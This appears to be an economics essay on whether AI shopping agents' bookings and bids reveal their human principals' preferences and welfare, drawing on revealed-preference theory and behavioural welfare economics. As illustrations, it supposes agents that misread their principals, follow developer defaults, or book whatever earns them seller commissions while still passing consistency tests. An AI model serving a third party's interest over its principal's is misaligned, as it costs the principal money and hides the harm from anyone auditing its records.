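# Treating AI agents' bids and choices as revealed preferences of their human principals

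## Reading an agent's choice as its principal's preference

Economists usually learn what people want by watching what they buy. A preference inferred from what someone chose when other options were available is called a revealed preference, and economists use such preferences to estimate how much a new service, tax or merger raises or lowers people's welfare. The method is more complicated when the choice is made by an AI agent, a system that chooses, bids or negotiates for a person (its principal). The agent's purchases leave the same sort of record as a person's would, with an item, a price, a date and sometimes a maximum bid. Whether such records can serve as welfare data, meaning evidence of how well off the principal is or would be, depends on how the agent made its choices.

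Suppose an agent estimates that a hotel room is worth $140 to its principal and books it for $100. If the principal had known everything relevant about the room, she would have paid at most $90. The recorded surplus is the agent's valuation minus the price, or $40. The true surplus uses the principal's informed valuation instead, so it is a loss of $10. An analyst who has only the booking system's log can compute the recorded surplus but not the true one.

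The size of the error doesn't depend on the price. If *a* is the agent's valuation, *v* the principal's and *p* the price, then recorded surplus minus true surplus is (*a* − *p*) − (*v* − *p*) = *a* − *v*, which is $50 here. The error harms the principal when the price is above $90 and up to $140, because the agent then buys a room that its principal would be better off without. Undervaluing the room is a mistake that is harder to see afterwards. An agent that valued the same room at $70 would pass it over at $80, so the principal would miss a $10 gain and there would be no purchase on record.

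### What a choice reveals

The method goes back to a 1938 article by the economist Paul Samuelson. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted a way to tell from a consumer's choices whether a price change had left her better off, so welfare was part of the idea from the beginning.

If a consumer buys one bundle of goods when another cost no more, she could have bought the other, so she must like the first at least as well. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, trace how economists turned this inference into a test. Samuelson's condition was that someone who reveals a preference for x over y should not reveal a preference for y over x on another occasion. In 1950 Houthakker extended the condition to rule out longer cycles, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Both men assumed that the economist could see what a consumer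 would buy at every possible price. In practice economists only ever have a finite list of purchases, and in 1967 Afriat worked out a version of the test for such data.

Suppose a hotel night costs $100 and a dinner costs $50. A traveller buys two nights and one dinner for $250, when one night and two dinners would have cost $200. A week later the two prices have swapped, and she buys one night and two dinners for $250, when her first bundle would have cost $200. Her choices fail the test because she bought the more expensive bundle each time, and no single ranking in which more is better can explain both purchases.

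Afriat proved that cycles of this kind are the only thing that can go wrong. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, set out the theorem, a list of purchases fits some continuous, increasing utility function (a rule that gives every bundle a score, with higher scores for more goods) if and only if it contains no cycle with at least one strict step, a step in which the rejected bundle was actually cheaper. The requirement that more be better matters, because a function that scored every bundle the same would fit any purchases whatever. In practice one looks for a number uₜ for each purchase t, and a positive number λₜ, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

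uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ).

Here x is the bundle bought and p is the list of prices, so the last part of the expression is how much more bundle s would have cost on the day of purchase t. The u's stand for utility, and λ is the utility of an extra dollar at the time. If bundle s would have cost no more that day, the inequality means its utility is no higher than that of the bundle the consumer bought. A computer can quickly check the whole set of inequalities by linear programming.

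Revealed preference tests check whether purchases are consistent with one another, so an agent can pass them while misrepresenting its principal. If an agent always booked hotels as though its principal loved rooftop pools, its choices would contain no cycles, and Afriat's theorem would guarantee a utility function that explains every booking. That function need not describe the principal, who might not even swim. Economists long treated a household as one consumer, but Demuynck and Hjertstrand report that purchase data frequently reject the restrictions this implies, which is why the field moved to models in which members have separate preferences and bargain. Several people with different tastes can fail the test, but a single agent with one consistent misconception about its principal will pass, so passing is weak evidence that the agent's choices reflect the principal's preferences.

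There is also a dispute over what a revealed preference is. On one reading of Samuelson, a preference is only a pattern of choice, with no state of mind behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a radical proposal that economists have largely not followed. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, doubts that this reading fits the young Samuelson, who on his account was arguing from around the middle of 1938 for a theory of choice built on utility, understood as a ranking. The difference matters somewhat in practice when a purchase is delegated. If a preference is only a pattern of choice, the hotel booking reveals one by definition, and the only question is whose it is. If the booking is instead evidence of what somebody wants, one can also ask how reliable that evidence is.

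### From choices to dollars

A ranking does not yet say how much anyone gained. For that, economists use willingness to pay, the highest price at which a person would still rather have the good than keep the money. One purchase gives only a bound. Someone who books at $100 was willing to pay at least $100, and if she declines the same room at $120, her limit lies somewhere between. (In the hotel example even this cautious inference fails, since the agent paid $100 for a principal whose limit was $90.)

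With many buyers and varying prices, the bounds together give a demand curve, which shows how many people buy at each price. Consumer surplus is willingness to pay minus price, summed over everyone who buys. Suppose five travellers would pay up to $150, $130, $110, $95 and $80 for a room. At a price of $100, the first three book, and their surplus is $50, $30 and $10, or $90 in total. On a graph, consumer surplus is the area under the demand curve and above the price. It is hard to measure in practice, as UChicago News explains, because one has to know how much more people would have paid, and ordinary sales data contain only what they did pay.

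The ride-hailing company Uber accidentally made it easier to isolate the effect of price on riders' choices. When demand exceeded the supply of drivers, Uber calculated a fare multiplier and then rounded it. Marginal Revolution's *What is the social value of Uber?* (2016) gives the example of 1.249, which became 1.2, and 1.251, which became 1.3. Riders in the two cases faced almost identical market conditions but noticeably different prices, so a difference in how many took the ride could be attributed to the price. Using almost 50 million such observations, Cohen, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, estimated that UberX produced about $2.9 billion of consumer surplus in four US cities in 2015, or about $1.60 for each dollar riders spent. Their rough estimate for the whole country was $6.8 billion.

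Estimates like this depend on the setting and the model. *Demand and Consumer Surplus in the On-demand Economy* estimates 72 cents of surplus per dollar for Uber and Lyft in New York City, using a demand model in which riders can switch to taxis and public transit. The two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but their estimates are far apart, and in both studies the riders chose for themselves.

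### When someone else does the choosing

Economists who infer a person's welfare from a purchase assume, usually without saying so, that the person who chooses is the one whose welfare they are measuring. US regulatory guidance comes close to stating this assumption. The Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-4 of 2003 told federal agencies to prefer revealed preference data to survey answers, other things equal, because market participants "enjoy or suffer the consequences of their decisions", in a passage that the Bureau of Land Management reproduces. A rider who accepted a surge fare, for example, both paid the fare and took the ride.

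Delegation breaks the assumption because the hotel agent weighed the rooms, but its principal will pay for one and sleep in it. The principal-agent problem is economists' name for the difficulties that arise when one party decides for another, with different information and perhaps different aims. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) treats shopping by large language models as a case of this problem. When the agent is human, the worry is often about motive. For example, an estate agent may prefer a quick sale to a good one.

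An AI agent can make the wrong choice with no such motive. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), which tests whether people convey their wishes better through past choices or written prompts, begins with a traveller who asks an agent for "the cheapest flight" from Melbourne to Washington. The agent finds it, but the itinerary has an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have wanted to avoid and did not think to rule out, and the ticket may be nonrefundable.

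Suppose the layover in that purchase added 20 hours and saved $60 compared with the next cheapest itinerary. If the traveller had chosen the flight himself, knowing this, an economist could treat the choice as a revealed preference and conclude that he valued his time in transit at no more than $3 an hour. The agent's booking gives the same figure, but only because one word in the request led it to minimise the fare. The traveller would have wanted it to weigh the fare against the hours. Such a difference between the objective an agent pursues and the one its principal would want it to pursue is a misspecification. A faithful agent ranks the options exactly as its principal's welfare does, so an economist could read its choices as though the principal had made them with full information.

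Better instructions help only up to a point. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare this limit to the incompleteness of contracts. A traveller cannot rank in advance every combination of fare, airline, layover and arrival time that a search might turn up, just as two firms cannot write a contract that covers every contingency. Something has to fill the gaps in the traveller's instructions, and whatever does will look like the traveller's own preferences in the data.

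Incomplete instructions are one source of error among several. Between a principal's welfare and an agent's recorded choice, a gap can open in five places:

1. The person's own choices miss their welfare. A tired traveller booking by hand might also pay $100 for a room worth $90 to her, and an agent that learned from her past bookings would repeat the mistake.
2. The person cannot state what they want, as with the flight.
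3. The agent infers it wrongly. Reusens and colleagues point out that agents do not observe preferences directly and work from stand-ins such as the prompt, earlier context, past behaviour and demographic information. If an employer paid for the principal's last five hotels, an agent could easily overrate what she would spend herself.
4. The agent has defaults or serves another interest. Developers' design choices shape what a model tends to pick, and Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that agents lean towards certain marketplaces or that a third party manipulates them.
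5. The agent or the principal acts strategically. Hadfield and Koh recall Thomas Schelling's point that it can pay to bargain through someone with different incentives from one's own, often someone less desperate for a deal. A principal who would pay $90 might have her agent behave as though $70 were the limit.

Ellis and Huang regard the second as the main source of error in their own setting, choices between lotteries. The mix could be quite different in other settings, and the errors could go in opposite directions. Strategic bargaining would tend to lower a buyer's recorded valuation, while a default towards expensive hotels would raise it. The $50 error in the hotel booking might come from one source or from several that partly cancel, and the log would show $140 in either case.

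### Why anyone would use the records anyway

A platform that wants to know whether a new hotel ranking serves its customers, or a regulator weighing a merger of two booking sites, needs to estimate what buyers gain. Agents' records are an obvious source because they are a by-product of trade, so nobody has to recruit or pay respondents. These records may also soon be plentiful. Reusens and colleagues cite a McKinsey forecast that commerce through agents could reach $3 trillion to $5 trillion worldwide by 2030.

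The records may also include a willingness to pay, which human sales data lack. Cohen and colleagues had to use a quirk of rounding to work out what riders would have paid. An agent that acts on an explicit valuation, or submits a maximum bid, can leave that number in the log, in dollars that can be compared directly with costs. Reusens and colleagues describe the next step, which is to combine the willingness to pay of each agent in a population into the market's demand curve. They also cite earlier work that estimated what language models would pay for particular features of a hotel room.

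Surveys, the usual alternative, are not very good either. The same passage of Circular A-4 warns that respondents may have too little incentive to think carefully, or may slant their answers. The guidance favoured market data because the people deciding had to live with the result. That reason does not clearly apply to an agent's purchase, because the real money it spends belongs to the principal.

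## What choices show about welfare, and whether a delegated choice counts

Economists have two common reasons for treating a person's own purchase as evidence of her welfare. The first is that she knows her aims better than anyone else does and shows them by what she picks. The second is that whoever decides on her behalf should follow the choices she would make herself, simply because they are hers, which doesn't depend on any claim about her aims. Both reasons are harder to apply to an agent's purchase, because it may not reflect the principal's aims and it isn't obvious that she chose it.

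*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel 2008, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2009) is based on the second reason and is the most careful attempt to derive welfare from conflicting choices. Bernheim and Rangel define welfare by choice, without reference to the person's underlying objectives. Bernheim explains in separate work that they do this because economists who try to infer well-being from choices, or to measure it directly, run into serious conceptual difficulties.

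### Ranking two hotels from choices alone

People often choose differently when nothing that matters to them seems to have changed. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which some students received a coffee mug and then named the price at which they would sell it. Their median valuation was $7.12. Other students, who chose between a mug and various sums of money, valued it at $3.12. An economist who wants to respect people's choices needs some rule for cases like this.

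Bernheim and Rangel describe a choice situation by its menu and by the conditions in which the person chooses. The conditions might include the time of day, the order of the options or the presence of a default. They are features that may affect what she picks, but that the analyst does not regard as part of what she gets. The analyst also decides which situations to take guidance from. Within those, x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If C(X, d) stands for the options she is willing to choose from menu X under conditions d, the rule is

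x P* y if and only if y ∉ C(X, d) for every admitted situation (X, d) whose menu contains both x and y.

This rule is demanding, because one contrary choice is enough to undo a ranking. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the ranking has no cycles if every finite menu occurs in at least one admitted situation. The ranking also never overrules an admitted choice, so if she picked an option from a menu, nothing else on that menu ranks above it. Any other ranking with this property leaves more pairs of options unranked.

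Suppose a traveller often visits a city with two hotels that charge the same price, one quiet and one central. She has always booked the quiet one, whether in the morning or at night, on her phone or her laptop, and whichever hotel was listed first. By the rule, the quiet hotel ranks above the central one. Then she has an agent book for her, and it chooses the central hotel, though the options and prices are the same.

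The ranking depends entirely on which bookings the analyst admits. If the analyst admits the agent's booking, and treats delegation as one more condition of choosing, neither hotel ranks above the other. Quiet no longer ranks above central, because central was chosen once when quiet was available, and central doesn't rank above quiet, because she repeatedly booked the quiet hotel herself. Her fifty bookings don't outweigh the agent's one, since the rule doesn't depend on how often each hotel was chosen. If the analyst excludes the agent's booking as suspect, quiet ranks above central again. An analyst who trusted only the agent would rank central above quiet.

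The same thing happens with dollar amounts. An agent might be willing to book a room at any price up to $140 when the traveller, choosing for herself, would pay at most $90. If both choices count, the room is better than keeping $80, which either would pay, and worse than keeping $150. At $100, the analyst cannot say whether the purchase helped, because the surplus could be anything from a $10 loss to a $40 gain. Bernheim and Rangel's version of compensating variation, the payment that makes up for a change in someone's circumstances, likewise has two values when choices conflict. They show that the two values converge as the conflicts shrink. If the agent's limit had been $92, counting its booking would hardly change the result.

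Analysts should first check whether the choices really conflict. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) discusses the philosopher Johanna Thoma's example of a woman who drinks coffee one day and tea the next, because on the second day she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Her choices are consistent once the description of each drink includes the occasion. Similarly, if the agent booked the central hotel for a trip with an 8 a.m. meeting downtown, it faced different options from the ones the traveller usually faces. But as Bernheim and Rangel point out, if analysts include every feature of the situation in the description of the options, no option ever comes up twice and past choices give no guidance.

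### Is the agent's choice hers?

Bernheim and Rangel discuss delegation, but their case is a social planner who must decide for a citizen. If the planner must give her a red car or a green one, he can sensibly ask which she would pick, because the colors stay the same whoever chooses. But the time of the choice and the identity of the chooser change when the decision passes to the planner. If the analyst described the options as "the red car, chosen by her" and "the green car, chosen by her", the planner could offer neither, so her choices couldn't guide him. Bernheim and Rangel therefore suggest treating such features as conditions of the choice rather than as part of the options.

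Bernheim and Rangel admit only the individual's own choices. Their method could be taken to admit an agent's bookings too, with "chosen by an agent" as the condition, because they say it applies whatever process generates a person's behaviour, including an algorithmic one. But their planner takes guidance from what the citizen would choose, and what some other planner once chose for her is not evidence. On this reading, an agent's booking is not among the choices they admit, so the analyst has no need to exclude it.

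Whether a delegated choice counts as the traveller's own depends largely on how much the agent decided. Suppose she writes, "Book the quiet hotel if it is under $110, otherwise the central one." Software that follows this instruction adds no judgment of its own, so it seems fair to call the booking a choice she made in advance. If she writes, "Find me somewhere nice near the conference," the agent has to decide what counts as nice, how near is near enough, and how many extra minutes of walking a quiet night is worth. That booking is partly her choice, but the log usually won't show which parts she decided and which the agent did.

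Under Bernheim and Rangel's standard, a booking that counts as her choice could still be thrown out as suspect, but only if she misperceived her menu, for example because she overlooked something, forgot it or wrongly predicted its consequences. They mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, which nobody takes to mean that they prefer to be hit by a car. Evidence from outside the choice can help show that someone misperceived a menu. In another of their examples, a man picks one option when he hears the alternatives described and a different one when part of the description is in writing. Evidence that the room was dark helps show that he misperceived the written part.

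Agents' logs may contain plenty of evidence that an agent misperceived its options. A log might show, for example, that the page with the noise complaints never loaded. Yet an agent can read every page correctly and still give too little weight to quiet. Because this is a misspecification rather than a misperception of the menu, an analyst who has already accepted the booking as the traveller's own choice has no ground for excluding it under Bernheim and Rangel's standard. It seems better to treat agents' choices from the start as outside evidence, which bears on the principal's welfare only if there is some further reason to think that the agent ranks the options as she would.

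Even when a person chooses for herself, her choice may not show what she would want others to choose for her. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, observe that if someone picks blueberries over huckleberries, an economist who concludes that others should pick blueberries for her assumes that her ranking is the same whether or not she does the choosing. Her behaviour cannot confirm this. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin note that a person who shares whenever she can may enjoy giving, or she may give to avoid guilt and wish that the opportunity had never come up.

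A traveller might feel guilty booking herself a luxury hotel but be delighted if someone else booked it for her. She always books the plain hotel for herself, while her agent books the luxury one. Bernheim and Rangel's rule, applied to both sets of bookings, leaves the hotels unranked, even though she isn't confused and the agent has served her well. The bookings would be the same if she disliked luxury and her agent defaulted to expensive hotels.

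### Can economists recover what she really wanted?

Leaving two hotels unranked is honest, but it doesn't much help a platform decide which to show first. Many economists think they can do better by working out what mistakes people make and correcting for them. Kőszegi and Rabin write that preferences are "revealed in behavior, even if they are not implemented by behavior".

Their method starts in a setting where preferences are obvious. Suppose a woman accepts a lower payoff to bet on tails after six heads in a row, and to bet on heads after six tails. If she likes money equally well however the coin lands, she must believe that the other side is "due", which is the gambler's fallacy. She then chooses between bets that pay in fruit. After six heads, she wants blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and after six tails she wants the opposite. Both times she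 attaches blueberries to the side she wrongly thinks is more likely, so she prefers blueberries. An economist who refused to consider mistakes could learn nothing about her taste in fruit from these choices.

An analyst could do this with an agent. Suppose that two websites offer the same room on the same terms for $100 and $94, and that the agent keeps paying $100. No traveller wants to pay more for the same thing, so the analyst learns something about the agent, perhaps that it never checks the cheaper site. If so, the agent never considered hotels listed only on that site, and its failure to book them is not evidence of what its principal likes. But Kőszegi and Rabin need a theory of the mistakes, including some circumstances in which mistakes do not happen. For a delegated purchase, the analyst may need one theory for the agent and another for the principal whose past bookings the agent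 learned from. The theory of the agent could go out of date whenever the developer changes the model.

Economists who study taxes and subsidies often estimate the size of people's errors without having to know the cause. In the approach associated with Raj Chetty, and with Douglas Bernheim and Dmitry Taubinsky, they estimate a wedge, the gap in dollars between what people will pay in everyday conditions and what they would pay if they were informed and attentive. For an agent, the wedge is its valuation minus the principal's informed valuation. To estimate it, an analyst could take a random sample of agents' bookings, show the principals everything relevant about the rooms, and have them make real choices at various prices. If the agents' valuations averaged $120 and the principals' averaged $105, the analyst would subtract $15 from the average recorded surplus.

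A wedge of $15 could also be the average of very different errors. If agents overvalued rooms by $65 for half the principals and undervalued them by $35 for the other half, the correction would be right on average for these bookings but wrong by $50 for every principal. The method also requires judging which conditions count as informed and attentive, which is fairly easy when the agent has missed a resort fee but much harder when a traveller's answers change with the order of the questions.

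The philosopher Daniel Hausman also favours correcting for mistakes, but he separates two steps that economists tend to run together: inferring preferences from choices and inferring welfare from preferences. As Infante and colleagues describe his account, a preference is a ranking that takes in everything the person thinks relevant, and satisfying it is not the same as being well off. Her preferences are good evidence of her welfare when she is well informed, is thinking of her own interests and is free of distortions such as inattention or excessive optimism. False beliefs can undermine either inference. In an example of Thoma's that Beck repeats, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado cream, so the choice doesn't show that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful.

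A delegated purchase depends on the agent's beliefs as well as the principal's. If an out-of-date page shows the quiet hotel as full, an agent's booking at the central one doesn't reveal how the agent ranks the two, let alone how the traveller does. Hausman's condition about self-interest also matters. If a traveller asks for a hotel near her elderly mother entirely for her mother's sake, the agent could satisfy that preference perfectly and the booking would still be poor evidence about the traveller's own comfort.

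Infante and colleagues doubt that people always have a true preference to recover. They imagine Joe, who takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is more prominently displayed in a cafeteria, and a "SuperReasoner" who has Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. Economists who want to strip out Joe's mistakes and keep his true preference have to suppose that SuperReasoner would choose the same food however the two were displayed. Infante and colleagues see no reason to believe this. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no fact about how much health is worth how much pleasure to someone like Joe. If reasoning doesn't settle the choice, he can take the more prominent food without violating any principle of reason. In their view, economists who assume otherwise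 picture each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and offer no psychological account of how that inner agent reasons.

If they are right, the traveller may have no settled view of how many minutes' walk a quiet night is worth. An analyst would then have no $90 figure to discover, and true surplus would be a range at best. An agent that worked out the traveller's "real" preference would be partly making it up.

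Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product at different tariffs, a household that picks a more expensive tariff for its level of use has made a mistake by its own standards. An agent that pays $100 for a room on sale at $94 has also made a mistake. Infante and colleagues' objection is far stronger when the choice is between a quiet room and a central one, because these options differ in kind.

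Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that correcting preferences can make sense without an inner rational agent. He suggests asking whether a person's attitudes fit together, which philosophers call structural rationality, and leaving aside how well she reasons. There is some evidence that people themselves care about this kind of consistency. Nielsen, in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reports a laboratory experiment with Rehbeck in which subjects had an incentive to say which axioms of choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy. They then chose between lotteries, and when their choices broke an axiom they had endorsed, they could reconsider. Many revised their choices to fit the axiom. This is good evidence that people regard some of their inconsistencies as mistakes. It doesn't show that only one consistent ranking was open to them, so a traveller who made her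 views about hotels consistent might have ended up preferring either one.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, argues that a preference can be a pattern of choice as long as economists describe the options as the chooser understood them. Sam, for example, chose what he took to be avocado cream, not wasabi. Thoma is answering a standard objection, that economists cannot infer preferences from choices without knowing what the chooser believes. She sees generality as one advantage of her view, because it does not depend on any particular process behind the decision. Beck objects that economists get the same generality if they treat a preference as whatever internal state plays the right causal role.

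Thoma's position would let an economist assign preferences to an AI agent without first deciding whether it has a mind. If the agent regularly books central hotels rather than quiet ones, it prefers central hotels in the relevant sense. But that preference is the agent's. Thoma's defence concerns how to describe a chooser, and it doesn't show how to infer the welfare of the person who will sleep in the room from the agent's choices.

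### What the decision to delegate reveals

The choice to use the agent is the only one in the process that clearly belongs to the principal. Economists can treat it as a revealed preference in the usual way. It shows that she preferred one arrangement to another, given what she believed about them.

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a survey of how AI agents may change markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect people to delegate for two main reasons. The agent may make a better decision, or it may make one that is no better, or even worse, but takes the person far less effort. In the second case, a principal can be right to delegate even if many of the agent's purchases are wrong.

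Suppose a traveller makes 20 trips a year. Finding a hotel herself takes an hour, which she values at $30, and an agent costs $5 a booking. On 16 trips the agent picks the hotel she would have picked. On the other four it picks one that is $50 worse for her. These errors cost her an average of $10 a trip, so delegating leaves her $15 a trip better off, or $300 over the year. She is right to keep using the agent, but an economist who took this as approval of all 20 bookings would be wrong about four of them.

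She might also be wrong about the arrangement itself. If the errors cost $40 a trip and she believed they cost $10, she would still delegate and would lose $15 each time. Kőszegi and Rabin give an example in which the same mistaken belief leads someone to choose badly both from a menu and between menus. Coin A has just come up heads three times. She can take a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, or one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. Thinking tails is due, she takes the second, which is worth $102.50 on average, although the first is worth $105. Coin B is new and offers slightly worse bets, one paying $120 on heads and $89 on tails, the other $84 on heads and $120 on tails. With no run of heads to mislead her, she takes the better one, worth $104.50. She would be better off with coin B, but if she can pick the coin she may well pick A, because it pays more and she thinks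 she can predict it. A principal choosing between an agent and her own judgement can make the same kind of error, and people in experiments have misjudged which of two agents served them better.

The traveller's decision in January to let an agent handle her hotels doesn't prove that she would endorse the central hotel in June, and it doesn't settle which booking should count when she and the agent disagree. Bernheim and Rangel consider using a choice between choices to decide which of them to respect, and reject the idea because the choice between choices is simply another choice situation. Giving it priority over the original ones requires a judgement that can't be based on choices alone, and defending that judgement by a still higher choice leads to a regress with no natural end.

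Approval of a particular booking is better evidence. If the agent shows her the central hotel and waits, her acceptance is her own choice between taking that room and refusing it to search again. It shows that she preferred the room to the trouble of refusing, but very little about what she thinks of the hotels the agent left out. She may also have given the choice little attention. Schrage, in *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, a working paper of August 2026, describes a finance chief who clears a queue of 17 agent recommendations past midnight. Someone who revises one recommendation in 17 defers to the agent about 94% of the time. As he says, that figure fits both an expert who trusts a well-tuned agent and someone who has stopped reading.

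### Whether agents make better choices than people

The person's own choices, the standard used so far, may not deserve that role. Shahidi and colleagues point out that people sample a large market and fall back on rules of thumb, whereas an agent can read every review and compare thousands of options without getting tired. They also note that a family may buy a home once a decade, while an agent can draw on the experience of millions of transactions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a related case for "choice engines", which use AI to help consumers overcome missing information and behavioural biases.

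We can put this argument in Bernheim and Rangel's own terms. If the traveller always booked late at night, looked at ten hotels out of 400, and never learned that the central hotel had soundproofed its rooms, her bookings are the suspect ones by their standard, because she misperceived her options. The agent had read about the soundproofing. An analyst who drops her choices and keeps the agent's would rank central above quiet, which may well be closer to what she would have wanted had she known.

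The agent here knows more than she does about which options are available. It also needs to know what they are worth to her, and a longer search doesn't help with that. Shahidi and colleagues expect this problem to vary a good deal between transactions. A person selling a home mostly cares about the price and how long the sale takes. A buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout, the age of the house and many other things, and small errors in reporting these preferences can add up. On this argument, agents' choices are most likely to be better evidence of welfare than people's own choices when the search is long and the aim is simple, as with choosing an energy tariff or finding the lowest price for a specific room.

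Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make it much easier to elicit preferences, so an agent could ask the traveller about dozens of small trade-offs over a year. An economist might learn more from her answers than from the bookings, at least if the traveller knew that the agent would act on what she said.

An analyst can also check whether an agent deserves this trust. When most of a person's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest replacing them with proxies, such as the choices of similar people whose decision-making is sound. Two people can count as similar if they choose alike in situations where neither's choices are suspect. For an agent, the analyst would compare its bookings with those the traveller made when she was rested and had all the facts. If they nearly always agreed, the analyst would have some reason to use the agent's choices in place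 of those she made half asleep. However, agreement on easy cases might not carry over to hard ones, and the test assumes that her rested choices are the ones that count.

Schrage argues that economists worry about the agent's loyalty when the harder problem is to say who the principal is. He starts from a 1978 essay in which Thomas Schelling treated self-control as a contest between a person's present and future selves. In Schrage's example, a finance chief instructs an agent to flag any vendor renewal with an increase of more than 5% before accepting it. At 11 p.m. she tells the agent to push one through. The agent must then side with either the tired self who wants the exception or the earlier self who made the rule. Someone has to decide which instruction reflects her welfare before anyone can say which action would be faithful to her.

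This problem arises in ordinary choices. In a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, which Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were presumably hungrier, than if they chose just after lunch. An agent that took their instructions at five o'clock would therefore order more chocolate bars than one that took them at two. Both agents could follow their instructions exactly, and an analyst who saw only the orders would estimate different levels of demand for chocolate from the same workers.

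Schrage's remedy is a charter, a set of standing instructions that the principal writes after reflection and away from temptation. The agent should report conflicts with the charter and let the principal resolve them. The system should also record what the principal committed to, what the agent proposed and what finally happened, so that the differences are visible. The paper has no data or formal model, but these records would be useful to an economist because a purchase log shows only what finally happened.

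Even with the charter, someone must still judge which self should win. Schrage gives priority to the reflective self because of the conditions in which she wrote the instructions. Bernheim and Rangel describe this kind of dispute, in which one side trusts the choice made in advance and the other replies that people properly appreciate a reward only in the moment. They think patterns of choice cannot settle it. An analyst who followed their rule and admitted both the two o'clock and the five o'clock instructions could not rank the apple and the chocolate bar for any worker who changed their mind.

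## Theory: what can be recovered from an agent's choices

Suppose sellers pay a booking agent a commission of $12 for each hotel night and $3 for each dinner, and the agent always picks whatever earns it the most. With $250 to spend, when a night costs $100 and a dinner $50, it buys two nights and one dinner. When the prices swap, it buys five nights. Like the agent that booked hotels for their rooftop pools, it will never fail Afriat's test, because its purchases maximize a utility function, 12 times the number of nights plus 3 times the number of dinners. That function is the agent's commission, and the principal may have preferred to spend more of the money on dinners.

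An analyst could catch this agent only if the commissions changed. If sellers paid higher commissions on dinners in some weeks than in others, the agent's purchases might become inconsistent with each other.

Consistency is still useful. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that people can extract money from language models by offering them combinations of bets that are sure to lose, and recommends revealed preference tests for evaluating and training models. A developer can use these tests without deciding which preferences the model should have, because a model can satisfy the axioms with any utility function. This is convenient for developers, but it makes the tests unhelpful for studying welfare, since training that removed every inconsistency from the commission agent would only make it better at earning commission.

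Economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. To use an agent's choices as welfare data, an analyst has to know how the agent's ranking relates to the principal's, and more choices of the same kind may never determine that.

### Goals and execution rules

An agent's choices depend on its goals and on its execution rule, the rule (usually hidden from the observer) by which it turns preferences, instructions and context into a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They were considering a machine that infers a person's preferences by watching her, but the argument applies just as well to a person watching a machine.

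They describe the goal by a reward function *R*, which scores every action in every situation, and the execution rule by a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour, π = *p*(*R*). They assume that she already knows all of it and can predict every choice, which makes her task as easy as possible. Even so, for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that produces π whatever the reward.

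If an agent always books the central hotel, three different accounts fit every booking it makes. It may want central hotels and be good at getting them, it may want to avoid them and get every decision backwards, or it may want nothing and book them by rote.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest account doesn't help, although the first account seems simpler. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. The backwards account is hardly any longer than the first, because it only adds a minus sign to each part. The by-rote account is about as short as possible, since a program for any planner and reward already contains what it takes to reproduce the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the account people would find reasonable is longer, because it has to include the size of every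 bias. For example, an irrelevant number can shift what people will pay, and a full account would have to specify by how much, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their results on simplicity assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

The bookings alone can't rule out the backwards account of a hotel agent, though nobody would take it seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, because they often agree when they judge each other's aims. These assumptions help less with an AI agent. One that keeps booking central hotels may have understood its principal well, but it may also be following a default or earning a commission, and none of these would be surprising.

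A longer history would not help either. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose that two possible worlds would produce the same records but require different actions. A procedure that uses only the records must give the same answers with the same probabilities in both. If it is right 70% of the time in one world, it can be right at most 30% of the time in the other. Any such procedure therefore fails at least half the time in at least one of the worlds. A reliable statement of what the person wants would resolve the ambiguity, as would an experiment or a good reason to rule out one of the worlds.

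*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices depend jointly on rewards, beliefs and how heavily the chooser discounts the future, and that different combinations can produce the same behaviour. An agent that books a nonrefundable room may be confident that the trip will go ahead, or may not care much about losing the money. Economists usually rule out some explanations by assumption. If they assume that the agent's beliefs are correct, they can tell these two apart.

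Another common assumption is that choosers pick better options more often, but not always. If *Q* is the value of an action, including whatever it leads to later, and π is the probability of taking it, then in a given situation

log [π(*a*) / π(*b*)] = *Q*(*a*) − *Q*(*b*).

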